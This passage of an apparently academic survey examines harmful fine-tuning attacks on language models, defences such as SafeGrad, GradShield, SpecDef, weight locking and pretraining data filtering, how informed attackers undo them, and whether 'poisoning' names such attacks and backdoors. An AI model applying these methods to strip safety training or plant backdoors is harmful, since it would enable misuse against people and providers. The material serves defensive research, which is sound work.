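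wᵢ = e^(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ/τ),

where the constant τ controls how strongly the weights react to differences in r. Leaving aside a factor for the length of the answers, the update is

θ ← θ − s Σ wᵢ∇ℓᵢ,

where θ is the model's weights, s the step size and ∇ℓᵢ the gradient of the loss on example i. If a batch has two examples with r = 3 and r = −2, and τ = 1, their weights are 0.993 and 0.007. Ordinary training would give each a weight of 0.5.

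Antibody also prepares the model before any customer fine-tunes it. It makes the loss on harmful examples nearly flat around the model's current parameters, so that these examples produce small gradients. It also trains the model to keep preferring refusals after a simulated harmful update, so that the weights wᵢ stay reliable for longer.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with 1,000 examples of school mathematics, 20 percent of which they replaced with harmful ones. Flattening alone reduced the harmful score from 23.9 to 13.0. Adding the weights reduced it to 4.4, and adding the training on refusals reduced it to 1.2. Accuracy on the mathematics was 15.1 percent with all three components, compared with 10.9 percent without any defence. Adding the weights lowered accuracy from 16.0 to 13.8 percent, and the training on refusals then recovered some of it. Antibody did less well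 on general instructions, where the harmful score was still 24.2 and the rate at which the model's answers beat a reference model's fell from 61.4 to 58.1 percent.

The formula for wᵢ also can't reduce the total weight of the harmful examples when p = 1, a limitation that doesn't show up in tests up to p = 0.25. The weights in a batch always add up to 1, so an example loses influence only if others gain it. If all sixteen examples in a batch are harmful and have the same r, each gets a weight of 1/16, as in ordinary training. At p = 1, the protection must therefore come mainly from the preparation.

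### Removing what conflicts with safety

Yi and colleagues leave the examples alone and change the update. At each step, their method, SafeGrad, calculates a gradient g_c from the customer's data and a gradient g_s from the safety data. If g_c · g_s is negative, a step that lowers the customer's loss also tends to raise the safety loss. SafeGrad then removes the conflicting component:

g′ = g_c − (g_c · g_s / ‖g_s‖²) g_s.

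The method updates the model with g′ + ρg_s. Suppose there are only two weights, g_s = (0, 1) and g_c = (3, −4). Training moves against the gradient, so the customer's data would push the second weight up, while the safety gradient would push it down. The projection gives g′ = (3, 0). With ρ = 1, the final gradient is (3, 1), so the first weight still changes as much as the customer's data would change it.

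For a sufficiently small step, moving against g′ leaves the safety loss unchanged, whatever is in the customer's file. But this holds only for the safety examples in the current batch. The projection also removes little of g_c. When the upload was entirely harmful, Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.16 between the two gradients, so g′ keeps almost 99 percent of the length of g_c, and a hostile file can still move the weights a long way.

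The safety loss is the other important ingredient. On each dangerous prompt, SafeGrad compares the released model's probabilities for the next word, P₀, with the tuned model's, P:

L_safety = average of Σ P₀ log(P₀/P).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It carries more information than a single example of a refusal because it covers every possible next word.

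At p = 0.2, the harmful score was 54.1 without a defence and 32.7 with plain mixing. SafeGrad's projection reduced it to 11.7 with an ordinary loss on example refusals and to 4.4 with the divergence. Some of the improvement over plain mixing may come from the greater weight of the safety data rather than from the projection. SafeGrad draws a safety batch at every step, while only about one in eleven examples in plain mixing is a safety example.

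SafeGrad lowered average accuracy slightly, from 94.3 to 93.7 percent across the five values of p, but it used 3.8 times as much memory-time (gigabytes of memory multiplied by hours) as ordinary fine-tuning.

SafeGrad did much worse when Liu and colleagues compared it with their own method than it did in Yi and colleagues' tests. Both groups fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on film reviews. Yi and colleagues report that SafeGrad cut the average harmful score from 53.1 to 2.9, or by about 95 percent, while Liu and colleagues found a drop from 34.2 to 16.1, or about half. Liu and colleagues adjusted all the model's weights instead of an adapter, trained for half as many epochs and used a different classifier to judge the answers. In a separate timing test, they found that SafeGrad took almost eight times as long as ordinary training.

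Entesari and Fazlyab also correct the gradient, but only when safety gets close to a limit. They object to average safety losses because an average can hide rare, severe failures. If the loss rises by 5 on 2 percent of safety examples and stays the same on the rest, the average rises by only 0.1, even though the probability of the safe answer falls by more than 99 percent on the affected prompts. They therefore limit the fraction of safety examples that get worse. In their main experiments, the tuned model's loss may exceed the released model's by more than 0.1 on at most 5 percent of safety examples. An increase of 0.1 lowers the probability of the whole safe answer by about a tenth.

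A count of violations has no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with a stricter condition:

average of max(1 + 10(Δᵢ − 0.1), 0) ≤ 0.05.

With these particular numbers, the expression in the maximum simplifies to 10Δᵢ, and the condition becomes

average of max(Δᵢ, 0) ≤ 0.005.

So the method still limits an average, but very strictly, and improvements on some prompts can't offset damage on others. If Δᵢ exceeded 0.1 on more than 5 percent of examples, the average would exceed 0.005, so the original limit holds too.

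When the customer's gradient would use up the remaining margin too quickly, the method adds the smallest correction that prevents this. With exact gradients and very small steps, the model would never leave the safe region, but real training estimates the gradients from small batches, so the model can still leave it. In tests at p = 0.5 on three models, the method consistently outperformed the other defences that Entesari and Fazlyab tried.

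### Holding the model near the released one

The theorem described in an earlier section bounds the damage if training keeps the weights within a distance r of the released model's. An experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests that limiting this distance is a poor way to protect a fine-tuning service. They trained a model on harmful examples while holding its weights close to their starting values. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance stayed at about 0.9, but the harmful score rose from 8 to 73. Ordinary training on a harmless task moved the weights by more than 2. To stop the harmful training, a provider would have to set r below 0.9, which would also block honest customers.

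The theorem is still true but of little use here, because there are many ways to change a model's behaviour without moving its weights far. Limiting how far the model's internal representations moved didn't work either, since the harmful score rose from 12 to 59 while that distance hardly changed.

Lu and colleagues therefore hold only one part of the computation in place. For each word or word fragment t that might come next, a language model calculates a score h · w_t, where h is a list of numbers called the final hidden state and w_t is a fixed list belonging to t. If h stays the same for a prompt, so do all the scores. Their method records h₀, the released model's final hidden state, for K dangerous prompts called anchors, and then minimises

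L_customer + (λ/K) Σ ‖h(x_k) − h₀(x_k)‖².

This directly controls only the first word of the reply to each anchor, but a reply that begins as a refusal usually continues as one.

With eight anchors, λ = 50 and p = 0.1, the harmful score of Llama 3.1 8B after training on film reviews was 5.8, compared with 67.8 without the defence. At p = 0.3 it was 7.3. A single anchor reduced the score to about 6, apparently because the model represents very different dangerous requests in similar ways. The average squared distance from an anchor was about 2.5 for unseen dangerous prompts and 6.8 for harmless ones. The method also reduced the harmful score on prompts with a backdoor trigger from 65.7 to 4.7.

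With eight anchors, training took only 7 percent longer, and accuracy on the film reviews fell from 94.6 to 94.2 percent. Raising λ to 200 lowered accuracy to 92.9 percent. As with any penalty, a fine-tuning file with a strong enough effect on training might outweigh this one, although the defence remained effective for 50 epochs in one test.

These methods probably hurt some honest customers more than these figures show. The harmless tasks in the experiments are mostly classifying film reviews and news stories and solving school mathematics problems, and none of them requires the model to do anything it would normally refuse. A firm that tests its clients' computer security might well need a model that does. Antibody would give the firm's examples low weights, SafeGrad would remove part of their gradient, and the anchors would keep the model refusing. These effects follow from how the methods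 work, but the experiments don't measure them.

### Screening uploads and testing the result

A provider can also remove examples or refuse whole files. The attacker still writes everything that remains, so η is still 1, but the argument that an attacker can submit anything no longer applies. If A is the set of files that the provider accepts, the worst case becomes

max over S in A of (harm done by the model trained on S).

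Making A smaller cannot raise this maximum, but it may exclude files that honest customers need. Screening can miss examples that look harmless but weaken a model's safety training. Akram and colleagues add that privacy rules or contracts may prevent a provider from inspecting everything a customer uploads.

GradShield, the method of Hu and colleagues, tries to judge examples by their effect on the model instead of their appearance. Ideally, the harmfulness of an example would be the safety of a model trained without it minus the safety of a model trained with it. Calculating this would mean retraining the model for every example, so GradShield uses an approximation:

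score = (gradient of the training loss on the example) · (gradient of the model's safety).

Training moves against the first gradient, so a high score means learning the example would make the model less safe. Scoring a file takes about as much computation as one epoch of training. Like Hampel's influence function, the score describes the effect of a small change near one starting point. It can be misleading if there are so many harmful examples that removing one makes no difference, so GradShield calculates it on the model as it was before fine-tuning.

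The provider first trains on the whole file and tests the result. If the model passes, the customer gets it, so most honest customers are unaffected by the filter. If it fails, GradShield removes the examples with the highest scores, trains again from the start, and tests both safety and performance on the task. It adjusts the cut-off and repeats this a limited number of times. If no version passes both tests, the provider rejects the request. Hu and colleagues summarise the attack success rate as consistently below 6 percent, but it was 25 percent when 90 percent of the examples were harmful, down from 97 percent without the filter.

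The safety test at the end can provide a guarantee even at η = 1, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the training data. Suppose the provider gives the tuned model 300 new prompts drawn at random from a trusted collection. If the model's true rate of harmful answers on such prompts were 1 percent or more, the probability of seeing none would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So if the model gives no harmful answers, the provider can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 1 percent. The test requires the same number of prompts whether the customer uploads ten examples or a million.

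The guarantee covers only prompts like those in the test, and only if the provider judges the answers correctly. Hu and colleagues assume an accurate safety test and do not consider backdoors. The guarantee also weakens with repeated attempts. If a provider trains and tests five versions, the chance that at least one unsafe version passes could be almost 25 percent. Bringing this back to 5 percent would take 459 new prompts for each test instead of 300.

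## Open weights: limits on the attacker's training budget

Someone who holds a model's weights can train it on their own machines, so the developer can't add trusted examples, screen the training file or test the result. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *SDD* that any constraint on such an attacker's data or training process is ineffective and that the defence must be in place before release. Counting the attacker's examples instead of measuring their share of the training data doesn't help here, because the attacker can collect more examples or train on the same ones again.

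But training still takes examples and compute. Researchers have therefore replaced η with the training budget, meaning the steps, examples or compute an attacker can use. They ask how much training it takes to make a released model harmful, and whether the developer can raise that amount in advance.

### The immunization conditions

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) formalized this idea in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, building on earlier proposals to make harmful uses of a model expensive. Their attacker has plenty of harmful examples but can't afford to train a language model from scratch. The attacker starts from the released weights and takes training steps that lower the loss on those examples. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness, such as the score of a toxicity classifier, and a threshold φ, the highest acceptable value.

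Let h(t) be the model's harmfulness after t steps. Strong resistance means that no amount of training takes the model past the threshold:

h(t) ≤ φ for every t.

Weak resistance requires this only within the attacker's budget T:

h(t) ≤ φ for every t ≤ T.

Weak resistance looks rather like a contamination bound, with T in place of η and φ in place of the target error ε.

A developer could achieve resistance by releasing random numbers instead of a trained model, so the framework adds further conditions. Stability means the immunized model performs about as well on harmless tasks as the original. Generalization means the resistance extends to harmful examples the defender didn't have when preparing the model. Trainability, which is optional, means harmless fine-tuning takes about as many steps as before. Rosati and colleagues warn that without trainability, honest users would have a reason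 to undo the defence.

A number of steps is an imperfect measure of cost, since one step may use ten examples or a thousand. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, count GPU-hours instead, the time for which an attacker needs the chips that run the training. Let C(f → p) be the cost of the cheapest way to bring a model f to performance p on some task, including failed attempts to find good settings. A protected version g of the model has a locking factor κ if, for every task and every p,

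C(g → p) ≥ κ · C(f → p).

An attacker with enough money can train an equivalent model from scratch, or train a new one to imitate the released model's outputs. Sakamoto and colleagues say that the costs of these two approaches are of the same order of magnitude, and that no defence can withstand an attacker who can pay them. Strong resistance, taken literally, is therefore possible only against a restricted set of attacks.

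### How weight matrices govern training speed

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to derive the number of training steps from the weights. Their theory starts from curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change.

Suppose a model has one weight θ and the loss is ½Lθ², where L is the curvature. The gradient is Lθ, so a training step of size s changes θ to

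(1 − sL)θ.

If s is greater than 2/L, each step overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it than it started, so training diverges. In a model with many weights, the direction with the highest curvature limits the step size for all of them. With L = 10,000, s must stay below 0.0002. In a direction where the curvature is 1, each step then covers less than 0.02 percent of the remaining distance, so halving that distance takes at least about 3,500 steps.

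Textbook results give the dependence in general. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to a solution. Plain gradient descent brings the size of the gradient below a tolerance e within about

(LD/e)²

steps. Nesterov's accelerated method, which has the best possible guarantee for methods that use only gradients, brings a convex loss within e of its minimum in about

√(2LD²/e)

steps. If a defender multiplies L by 10,000, the first number grows by a factor of 100 million and the second by a factor of 100. Both formulas give a number of steps that is always enough. They don't prove that a particular fine-tuning task needs that many, so they fall short of a lower bound on the attacker's cost.

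The defender can raise L through the weight matrices. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input x by three weights in turn, giving the output cbax. Differentiating with respect to a and then c leaves bx, so part of the curvature is proportional to the middle weight b. For matrices, the corresponding quantity is the largest singular value, σ₁, the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Rosati and colleagues prove a bound of the form

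largest curvature ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(W) · σ(B) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂,

where W is a weight matrix, and A and B depend on the data and on other parts of the network. The cosines measure how well the matrices line up. Unless one of the other factors is zero, the defender can make the curvature as large as desired by raising σ₁(W).

SpecDef, a defence by Rosati and colleagues, multiplies some singular values in a few layers by a factor α and compensates elsewhere, so the model's answers stay practically the same. According to Rosati and colleagues, many language models stop learning when the learning rate falls below about 10⁻⁶, because the updates become too small to have an effect. With α around a million, the only stable learning rates may be lower than that.

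The SpecDef experiments used a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which an earlier method had removed biological knowledge. The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the score above 60 percent in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at α = 10,000, training diverged almost immediately at all five learning rates. Most earlier defences in the comparison lasted between 20 and 66 steps at the highest rate.

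SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning too, so it fails the trainability condition. It might still be useful against accidents, such as a company unintentionally weakening a model's safety training.

### The limit against an informed attacker

An attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training by using a larger model. Rosati and colleagues prove that if the largest singular value in the protected model is M, a model with about k times as many layers can compute the same function with a largest singular value of at most

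M^(1/k).

For M = 1,000,000, using three times as many layers reduces the value to 100, and using six times as many reduces it to 10. The resources the attacker needs therefore grow only with the logarithm of M. Another theorem extends the limit to defenses other than SpecDef. It shows that, under standard assumptions about the data and the network, a defender can raise the curvature without bound only through the weight matrices.

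In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, an attacker needed a model about 4 times as large as the protected one to undo a defence of strength α = 100,000, and about 10 times as large for α = 10 million. Making the defence 100 times as strong thus increased the size of the model the attacker needed by a factor of only 2.5. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such methods may deter attackers with little skill or money but can't provide security against determined ones.

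The attacker may actually need even fewer resources. Rosati and colleagues consider attacks that use far fewer resources unlikely, but Sakamoto and colleagues argue that an informed attacker can detect and reverse the known transformations of this kind with negligible resources.

Sakamoto and colleagues therefore raise the cost in another way. A computer running a model can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, but training has to store or recompute them to calculate gradients. Their method replaces parts of the model with long chains of thin layers that produce nearly the same outputs. They prove that the cost of ordinary fine-tuning rises at least in proportion to the width of the model divided by the width of the thin layers. The proof assumes that stored layer results use most of the memory and that the modified model needs as many training tokens as the original.

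In experiments on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuning the locked model to its best loss took at least 6.4 times as much computation as bringing the original to the same loss. Locking also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 40.3 to 36.8 percent. Honest users need the same extra computation as attackers to fine-tune the locked model.

### Training for longer

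Most defence papers test a fixed amount of training, although an attacker can train for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if the attacker does. It first sorts fifteen defences by intended effect. "Anchoring" defences are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. "Self-destruction" defences let the model learn it but are meant to ruin its general ability in the process. SDD, for instance, trains a model to answer dangerous requests with good but irrelevant text, such as instructions for making coffee. Training the model away from these answers is supposed to damage its ability to follow any instruction.

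The 15 defences also fall into four templates according to the loss they minimise. In the table, L_align is the loss on refusals and ordinary tasks, L_h is the loss on harmful answers, and R is a penalty that differs between methods. One method uses two templates, so the counts add up to 16.

| What the defence aims for | Simplified loss | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour survives any small disturbance δ from a set Δ | max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) | 6 |
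| The model loses internal features useful for harmful answers | L_align − βL_h + αR | 2 |
| The model behaves as intended at θ′, its weights after a short simulated attack | L_align + λR(θ′) | 6 |
| Learning harmful answers damages general ability | L_align + L_couple | 2 |

All four templates assume a limited attacker. For example, the disturbance stays within Δ, or the simulated attack lasts a few steps. Nothing keeps a real attacker within those limits after the weights are released.

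Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences, covering every template except the removal of internal features, on four open-weight models. The attack trained each model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or 3,375 steps. They repeated it at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. Another model scored the answers to 1,000 dangerous prompts on the StrongREJECT scale, which measures how useful an answer is for the harmful request and runs from 0 to 1.

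In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 (range 0.022 to 0.520). That count includes even very small rises, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended one reached 0.528. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended runs, so any delay was often short.

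There were exceptions. A defence called VAA kept the harmfulness of Zephyr 7B at or below 0.069 throughout, but it had already lowered the model's score on general questions from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack. On Qwen3 8B at the highest learning rate, the attack on VAA ended with a harmfulness of 0.241. The resulting model was not very useful, however, because its general score fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about what guessing would achieve on questions with four options.

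Each run used a single random seed, and all of them used the same set of harmful examples. The attacks also lasted only three epochs, so VAA might fail on Zephyr after a longer one. Defences are hard to compare across papers. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of attack, reports that researchers use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success.

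### Removing the knowledge before training

One reason fine-tuning can quickly remove a model's refusals is that the model can already produce the answers. If the pretraining data left out the relevant facts, the attacker has to supply them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

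The stronger filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main pretraining data. A weaker version used a trained classifier in the last stage of pretraining to keep harmless documents that the keywords had flagged. All the filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model. It greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the target subjects, with no apparent loss of ability in unrelated ones.

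O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best defences applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid the other defences they tested.

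They acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and someone who can run 100 steps can usually run a few thousand more. They think good data may be harder to get than compute. Creating the WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. If so, the number of distinct examples would matter after all, because of scarcity rather than any limit set by a defender.

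Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt. Filtered models scored well when the test included a passage with the answer. A second defence, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text and did help in this test. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it a passage containing the answer.

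Filtering seems less useful against harmful tendencies, such as writing abusive text or complying with dangerous requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because specific facts appear in only a small part of the training data, while a model can be abusive without any precise knowledge.

### Later tests of filtering

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues included the model with the stronger filter in their comparison. It passed 60 percent on WMDP-Bio after about 126 steps at the highest learning rate, but was still below 48 percent after 510 steps at a third of that rate.

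The 126 steps don't directly contradict the figure of 10,000. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the full WMDP-Bio test, so they used selected questions that are harder to answer with such tricks. Some of the rapid improvement in the later test may come from learning how to take the test rather than learning biology.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, make a more basic objection. They prove that the absence of information doesn't guarantee slow learning. In their example, the input x is −1 or 1, the right answer is also x, and the model predicts ax. The developer releases it with a = 0, so its output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The loss is

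½(a − 1)²,

and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step of size 1 gives a = 1, and the model is always right. It can learn this quickly because the input already contains what it needs. A language model trained on filtered text might similarly know enough general biology to learn the missing parts quickly.

Rosati and colleagues rescaled some weights of the Deep Ignorance models, which changed how fast the models learn without changing their answers. After 293 training steps, the unfiltered model got 68.9 percent of the training questions right and the filtered one 58.5 percent. With rescaled weights, the filtered model reached 69.3 percent. A different rescaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the original filtered one. Rosati and colleagues infer that filtering may provide little or no resistance once one takes such changes into account.

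This evidence seems too weak to rule out some effect of filtering. On questions left out of the training, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0 percent and the unfiltered one 60.0 percent, though the difference is uncertain with only three runs of each. The experiment also ran for far fewer steps than the original 10,000. It does show that the measured advantage of filtering depends partly on how the developer happens to scale the weights, which an attacker can easily change.

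*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. It also finds that removing viral proteins from the training data makes protein models worse at modelling them without harming performance on other proteins.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine filtering with active suppression in *DETER*. During pretraining on filtered text, they insert steps that raise the model's loss on the unwanted subject. They used medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, the suppressed model needed more than 20 times as many medical tokens as a model that was only filtered to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical text. O'Brien and colleagues had tried something similar by adding false biology texts to the training data, but found no convincing improvement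 over filtering.

### Budget bounds and contamination bounds

A budget bound doesn't depend on η, so it can be informative even when the attacker supplies every example. But the attacker chooses the budget after seeing the released model, and the developer of an open-weight model can't enforce a limit on it. The developer can only try to change what the attacker can achieve with a given budget. A learner facing contaminated data sometimes has more control, since it can restrict who contributes examples or add trusted ones.

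The two kinds of bound also differ in which attacks they cover. Kearns and Li's guarantee holds for everything an adversary might do with a share η of the examples, even with unlimited computing power. For open weights, a comparable guarantee would have to cover the fastest attack. If τ(A) is the number of steps that attack A needs, the protection is

τ = min over all allowed attacks A of τ(A).

An attack that succeeds in 500 steps proves that τ is at most 500. Even if a hundred attacks haven't succeeded after 10,000 steps, another might need only 50. Experiments can therefore refute a claimed budget bound but can't prove one. O'Brien and colleagues similarly say that their own tests give only a lower bound on how badly the model could behave.

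The theorems about training budgets don't fill this gap. The step counts in convergence theory are guarantees for the person doing the training, and Sakamoto and colleagues' proof that an attacker needs more training covers only ordinary fine-tuning. The limit on curvature-based defences is a firmer result, but it favours the attacker. The main evidence that any defence resists an informed attacker is still experimental. For contamination, by contrast, Kearns and Li prove both that a learner can succeed below a certain share of contaminated data and that no learner can succeed above a slightly larger share.

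Sakamoto and colleagues point out that even a proven locking factor would apply only to one adaptation of the model at a time. An attacker could recover an ordinary, unlocked model once and then give it away. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that this recovery takes about as much compute as the developer used to lock the model. If it takes 1,000 GPU-hours and 100 people use the copy, that is 10 GPU-hours per person.

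## Whether "poisoning" is the right word when one party supplies all the data

Someone who retrains their own copy of an open-weight model usually gets the model they wanted, and nobody has secretly added bad examples to their data. Many researchers still call such training "poisoning", a term from work on outsiders corrupting spam filters and anomaly detectors. The word matters in practice because most defences against poisoning rely on someone who wants to remove the bad data.

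### What researchers have meant by poisoning

Kloft and Laskov use "poisoning" to mean injecting specially crafted points so that an anomaly detector accepts a malicious request as normal. Borrowing terms from file permissions, they say the attacker can "append" (add new points) but not "write" (change stored ones). The server's operator wants to catch attacks, and the detector learns from new requests that nobody has checked.

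Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), give a similar definition. Their attacker usually can't reach an existing training database but can supply new examples, for instance through an online repository that collects malware for training detectors. In the attack they study, the attacker adds a point x_c to the training data and tries to make this sum as large as possible:

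L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − y_k f(x_k)).

Here f is the classifier trained with x_c included, and the pairs (x_k, y_k) are test examples from the clean distribution, with labels of 1 or −1. A term is zero if the classifier gets an example right by a large enough margin, and grows as the classifier gets it more wrong. The operator wants the sum to be small and the attacker wants it to be large, so their aims are exactly opposed.

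Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can modify a fixed number of training examples in any way and wants to install a backdoor and keep it covert. The attacker might publish web pages that end up in the pretraining data, or infiltrate the outside contractors who help produce fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues note that the feasibility of infiltrating contractors is less well studied.

Recent definitions disagree about whether clean data must remain. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), the adversary adds a set of bad examples to a clean set, with

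|D_poison| ≪ |D_clean|,

which means that the bad set is much smaller. At full control D_clean is empty, so the condition fails. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that a data poisoner controls "a subset of the training data". *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) requires only that someone with access to the training set injects malicious samples.

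*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest definition, which counts any adversarial attack on the training or fine-tuning of a language model. It also criticizes the word as "underspecified" and distinguishes two kinds of poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker gives bad data to a victim, who trains a model on it. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training and gives the finished model to the victim. Someone who retrains a model and keeps it fits the broad definition but neither kind, because no victim receives bad data or a finished model.

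### Which conditions are necessary

These definitions suggest five conditions for poisoning. The learner's operator has a goal, someone else supplies the data, that person chose the examples to defeat the goal, the operator doesn't know this, and some clean data remain.

Bad data has nothing to spoil unless an operator has a goal for the model. Biggio and colleagues' attacker needs test examples from the clean distribution to calculate how much damage a training point does. If the person who supplies the data also decides what the model is for, that person chooses the test examples too, and successful training makes the loss on them small. Poisoning seems to require an operator whose goal the data can undermine, because otherwise every fine-tuning job that changed a model's behaviour would count as poisoning.

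The data must then come from someone whose aims differ from the operator's. This person can be an insider, such as an employee who doctors the company's training file. It would be odd to say that an operator who writes bad examples by accident has attacked their own model.

A data set can be called "poisoned" if it contains harmful material, whether or not anyone intended the damage, but an attack requires someone who chose the material. The difference matters for the theorems because a learner can tolerate random errors in almost half of the labels but only a small share of examples that an adversary chooses.

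A data supplier who intends to defeat the operator's goal isn't always in the wrong. *TextCloak* (2026) is a method for owners of text to alter it before publication so that it is useless to anyone who fine-tunes a language model on it without permission. The owner deliberately frustrates the trainer's goal with data that look ordinary. *TextCloak* contrasts this with data poisoning on the grounds that poisoners have malicious purposes. However, the mechanism is much the same, and the contrast rests on a judgement about who is entitled to use the text.

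An operator can be poisoned even if it suspects that some of its data is bad. Kearns and Li's learner may know an upper limit on the malicious error rate η and still be vulnerable, because it can't tell which examples are bad. But a provider that recognises a harmful file and trains on it anyway is closer to an accomplice than to a victim.

A clean remainder seems the least necessary of the five. The ordinary meaning of "poisoning" doesn't require one, although the contamination bounds do. Kloft and Laskov use the word even when the attacker sends all the new traffic, though the detector's original points are still clean in that case. A clearer example is a hospital that buys its whole fine-tuning file from one contractor, who has deliberately put wrong treatment guidelines into it, so that η = 1. It would be strange to call this poisoning only if the hospital had added one example of its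 own.

### Six cases

The table applies these conditions to six cases. The last column gives the term that fits best in NIST's taxonomy.

| Case | Bad share η in the run | Who is mistaken about the data or model | Who may suffer | NIST's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone plants web pages in pretraining data | small | the developer | the developer and its users | data poisoning |
| A dishonest contractor writes fine-tuning data | up to 1 | the company that ordered the data | the company and its users | data poisoning |
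| A customer uploads only harmful examples to a service | 1 | the provider, unless it recognises the file | targets of the misuse, and the provider | fine-tuning circumvention |
| A customer's innocent data weaken a model's safety | 0 | the customer and the provider, though nobody deceived them | the customer, its users and perhaps the provider | none, since nobody is attacking |
| A person retrains their own downloaded copy | 1 | nobody | targets of the misuse, if there are any | fine-tuning circumvention |
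| That person passes the copy on with a hidden backdoor | 1 | the people who download it | those people and their users | model poisoning |

The share of bad data is a poor guide to which cases count as poisoning. It is 1 for the person who retrains their own copy of the model and deceives nobody, but it can also be 1 for the contractor, who deceives the company.

A customer who uploads harmful examples to a fine-tuning service is the hardest case to classify. The provider runs the learner and doesn't want it to help criminals, and the customer supplies data that defeat this goal. If the provider doesn't notice, the case meets every condition for poisoning except that some of the data must be clean. But the provider has also agreed to adapt the model to the customer's data, and by that standard the training succeeds.

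The customer's motive might settle whether "poisoning" is the right word. Huang and colleagues describe customers who want to get the provider into trouble, and these customers are attacking the provider. A customer who only wants instructions for a crime is more like someone who lies to a shopkeeper about what a product is for. This customer may also hurt the provider but isn't trying to.

Li and colleagues confirmed in their own tests that purely benign samples can weaken the safety of instruction-tuned models. The result may be just as dangerous as deliberate poisoning. "Poisoned" might describe the outcome, but there was no poisoner, because neither the customer nor the provider wanted it and nobody chose the examples to cause it.

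The last two rows of the table can involve the same training file and the same weights. While the person keeps the backdoored model to themselves, nobody is mistaken about what it does. If they publish it as a harmless model, the people who download it are the victims, even though they received none of the training data. Whether "poisoning" is the right word can therefore depend on what someone does with the model after training.

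Publishing the copy also changes who can defend themselves. According to Huang and colleagues, defence is more realistic when the publisher is the attacker, because the people who download the model control its later training and use. They can train it further or decide not to deploy it. But NIST notes that some backdoors survive both fine-tuning and additional safety training. If the publisher hosts the model instead of releasing it, users can only send it queries.

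### Poisoning with a bad share of 1

*No, of Course I Can!* (2025) comes closest to describing the hostile customer as a poisoner with η = 1. In a discussion of data poisoning, it notes that OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave attackers direct control over 100 percent of the fine-tuning data, except that OpenAI rejected overtly harmful examples. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) also classifies attacks on fine-tuning as poisoning, and Fendley and colleagues' definition of poisoning covers them.

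A good argument for using "poisoning" even when one party supplies all the data is that training works the same way whoever wrote the data, since each step depends on the examples and the current weights. If a file weakens a model's safety when a stranger has planted it, it will do the same when a customer uploads it on purpose. A method that scores examples by their effect on safety works equally well in both cases. There is also no obvious reason to change the name when the attacker's share rises from 99 to 100 percent.

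The hospital example supports the last point, but the hostile customer starts at η = 1 rather than gradually crowding out someone else's honest data. The older vocabulary can also make it unclear who wrote the rest of the file. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) uses "data poisoning" for an attacker who mixes specially selected harmless examples into a task data set. It defines the "poisoning ratio" as the selected examples' share of the total, which can be low even though the attacker supplies the whole file.

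Another objection to the word "poisoning" is that it suggests defences that nobody may have a reason to use. *Evolving Safety Landscape* sorts defences against poisoning by when they act. A defender can remove suspicious samples before training, favour reliable samples or limit the effect of bad ones during training, and use a small clean data set to detect or repair a poisoned model afterwards. A provider can try all of these on a customer's fine-tuning job, but someone who deliberately retrains their own copy of a model has no reason to use any of them.

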